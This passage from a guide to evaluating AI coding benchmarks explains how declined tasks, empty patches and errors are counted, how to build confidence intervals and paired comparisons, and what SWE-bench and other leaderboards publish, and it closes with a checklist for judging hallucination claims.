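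The guide also counts likely infrastructure failures, but these overlap with the unresolved tasks and errors, so adding them would count some tasks twice.

The file that an evaluator submits for testing contains only the task's name, the model's name and the patch. If an agent writes "I can't solve this" and submits nothing, the file contains an empty patch and no reason for it. A fourth field could record whether the agent declined. The testing software stores results by run name and task, so an evaluator who reuses a run name for a forced-answer run will get the old results back, even if the patches are new.

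How missing patches are counted can reverse a ranking. *Reference Tables*, published by the software company nilenso, analyses the logs of two models on 730 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The error rates below are calculated from nilenso's counts.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 319 | 265 |
| Submitted a patch that didn't resolve the issue | 399 | 358 |
| Submitted no patch | 12 | 107 |
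| Overall error rate if no patch counts as declined | 55% | 49% |
| Overall error rate if no patch counts as wrong | 56% | 64% |

GPT-5 looks more careful under the first rule and less reliable under the second. The logs support the second rule because none of the recorded statuses indicates a decision to decline. All 12 of Claude's missing patches and 106 of GPT-5's 107 came from runs that ended in an error, a timeout or another limit. The other GPT-5 run has no recorded status.

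The second rule may still be unfair to GPT-5 itself. nilenso found that 92% of its failed steps involved problems with the agent's tools, such as a stray bracket at the end of a command, so a different setup might have produced more patches. GPT-5 also submitted 185 patches in runs that had an error or hit a limit, compared with 75 for Claude, and some of these may be unfinished work.

### How uncertain the rates are

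Model C answered 20 tasks and got one wrong, a selective error rate of 5%. The usual formula for a margin of error gives a 95% interval from −5% to 15%, but an error rate can't be negative. The exact interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. The chance of seeing at most one error in 20 answers is about 2.5% if the true error rate is 25%, and the chance of seeing at least one is about the same if the true rate is 0.1%. Model C could therefore be nearly perfect or wrong a quarter of the time. With 10 errors in 200 answers, the observed rate would still be 5%, but the interval would narrow to about 2% to 9%.

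In the study of invented packages, Churilov used Wilson intervals, which are easier to calculate and avoid negative rates. For Model C, the Wilson interval runs from 0.9% to 24%.

Scores and combinations of rates need a more general method, such as resampling by task, known as the bootstrap.

1. Draw 200 tasks at random from the benchmark's 200, allowing repeats.
2. Recalculate every rate and score from the drawn tasks.
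3. Do this a few thousand times.
4. For each rate, take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Moon drew 2,000 resamples for the study of stated thresholds and used the same ones for every model and prompt, so that differences between models didn't come from different draws. Resampling understates the uncertainty when a model makes no errors. If all 20 answers are correct, every resample has an error rate of zero, although the exact interval extends to 17%.

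Resampling should keep all of a task's results together. If an evaluator runs 200 tasks five times each, the benchmark still has only 200 tasks. Suppose a model passes 55% of the tasks and gets the same result on each one every time. The margin of error is about 7 percentage points however often the evaluator repeats the run, but treating the 1,000 results as separate tasks would wrongly reduce it to about 3. Tasks from the same software project can also resemble each other. The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks from only 12 projects, so anyone who wants to predict performance on other projects should resample whole projects, which usually gives a wider interval.

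### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Model A solved 120 of the 200 tasks and Model B solved 110. If they had attempted different tasks, the five-percentage-point gap would have a margin of error of about ten points and could easily be due to chance. Because they attempted the same tasks, we can look only at those on which their results differed.

| | Tasks only A solved | Tasks only B solved | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
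|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 10 | 0 | 0.2% |
| Second case | 30 | 20 | 20% |

If the models were equally good, each task that only one of them solved would be equally likely to have been solved by either. If Model A solved all ten such tasks, that is strong evidence that it is better, but 30 out of 50 isn't, even though each model's pass rate is the same in both cases. Readers therefore need the results for each task as well as the totals.

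To compare two systems' scores, an evaluator can use a paired permutation test, which randomly swaps their results within each task and checks how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. Kalai and colleagues ran 200,000 permutations to compare models with and without the consistency check. They scored the unchecked model on the same two answers that the check used, which removed much of the random variation. Selective error rates are harder to pair because the models may answer different tasks, but the evaluator can resample the tasks and recalculate both models' rates each time.

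Comparing many models makes it more likely that some differences will appear significant by chance. Churilov compared five models, which form ten pairs, so the study applied Holm's correction, which requires the smallest of the ten p-values to be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on. Seven of the ten differences remained significant when measured per package mention, and eight when measured per response.

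Repeated runs measure a different kind of uncertainty, the randomness of the model. SWE-rebench, another leaderboard for coding agents, warns that reporting only an agent's best run overstates its ability. If a model's pass rate has a standard deviation of two points across runs, the best of five runs will be about 2.3 points above its average. A report should give the average and the spread, along with the number of tasks that the model declined in some runs and answered in others.

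Choosing a confidence cut-off after seeing the results is misleading in the same way. Suppose an evaluator tries ten useless confidence signals on a model that gets 27% of its answers wrong, and each signal releases 20 answers at random. There is about a 50% chance that at least one signal will appear to reduce the error rate to 10% or less. Choosing the signal and the cut-off on separate calibration tasks prevents this. If there are too few tasks for that, the evaluator can use cross-fitting, which means dividing the tasks into five parts, choosing the cut-off on four, applying it to the fifth, and repeating this for each part.

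Writing down the analysis in advance guards against making less obvious choices, such as which failures to exclude, after seeing the results. For the latest version of the package study, Churilov committed to a plan before checking any names against the live registries, then published a log of 20 changes to the plan, with the date and reason for each.

### What coding leaderboards publish

SWE-bench gives one result for each entry, the percentage of tasks resolved. Its default view shows models that were all run with the same simple agent, which makes them easier to compare. But SWE-bench cautions that results from versions 1 and 2 of that agent aren't necessarily comparable, partly because the two versions send commands differently.

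An outsider can learn more from the files behind the leaderboard. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) reports that submissions include the testing software's output and the agents' execution logs. The output separates empty patches from failed ones, and the logs may show whether an agent gave up deliberately, though someone still has to read and label them.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-bench Verified* collects the results of 134 systems on each of the 500 tasks, which is enough for a paired comparison of any two systems' pass rates. But each result is marked only correct or incorrect, so readers can't tell whether a system answered a task wrongly or declined it.

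LiveCodeBench has the same limitation. Hugging Face's *Introducing the LiveCodeBench Leaderboard* (2024) defines the leaderboard's main score as correct answers divided by attempts. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026), a separate leaderboard, adds token prices, tokens per test and response times, but no count of declined tasks. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on it because the top scores are high and close together.

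A pass rate sets an upper limit on both the overall and the selective error rate, since neither can exceed the share of unsolved tasks. Claude Fable 5.1, which led Vals AI's list in September 2026 with 90.5%, can't have an error rate above 9.5%. GPT-4o mini solved 26%, so its error rate could be anywhere from zero to 74%. The missing counts therefore matter most on benchmarks where models leave many tasks unsolved.

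Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* gives margins of error. Its early results list Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 43.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 42.7%. With 730 tasks, each score has a margin of about 3.6 points, so the order of the two models is uncertain. Outsiders can't check the whole benchmark because 276 of its 1,865 tasks come from private code, according to Scale Labs. SWE-rebench discusses the standard error of its results, pass@5 and tokens per problem, which help readers judge stability and cost.

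| Leaderboard or dataset | What it publishes | What an outsider can work out | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Percentage resolved, with logs for submissions | Empty patches, and possibly refusals | A ready count of declined tasks |
| Stanford AIMS Lab | Correct or incorrect for each task | Paired tests of pass rates | Wrong versus declined |
| Vals AI, LiveCodeBench | Accuracy, price, tokens and response time | An upper limit on the error rate | Wrong versus declined |
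| Scale AI, SWE-Bench Pro | Percentage resolved and margin of error | Missing patches, from the run logs | Whether the agent chose to stop |
| SWE-rebench | Solve rates, standard error, pass@5 and tokens | Stability and cost | Wrong versus declined |

The published scores for all five include the pass rate but not the coverage. A leaderboard could report coverage by adding one column for declined tasks, provided its prompt includes instructions for declining and its software records when models do so.

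### A checklist for judging a claim

If a company announces that its new coding model hallucinates half as often as the old one, these questions help a reader judge the claim.

- Does "hallucination" mean any wrong program or only ungrounded code, and what is the denominator?
- Can you work out the numbers of correct, wrong and declined tasks? The total and two independent rates are enough.
- Did the pass rate or coverage fall? If so, the model may simply be declining more.
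- Were all the tasks solvable? If not, look for separate results on the impossible ones.
- What did the prompt tell the model about declining and about the cost of an error?
- How did the evaluator label warnings, empty patches and timeouts?
- Do the results describe one program per task, or the best of several programs or runs?
- Did both models attempt the same tasks, and is the difference larger than chance would explain?
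- Did the evaluator choose any confidence cut-off on separate tasks?
- What did each correct program cost?
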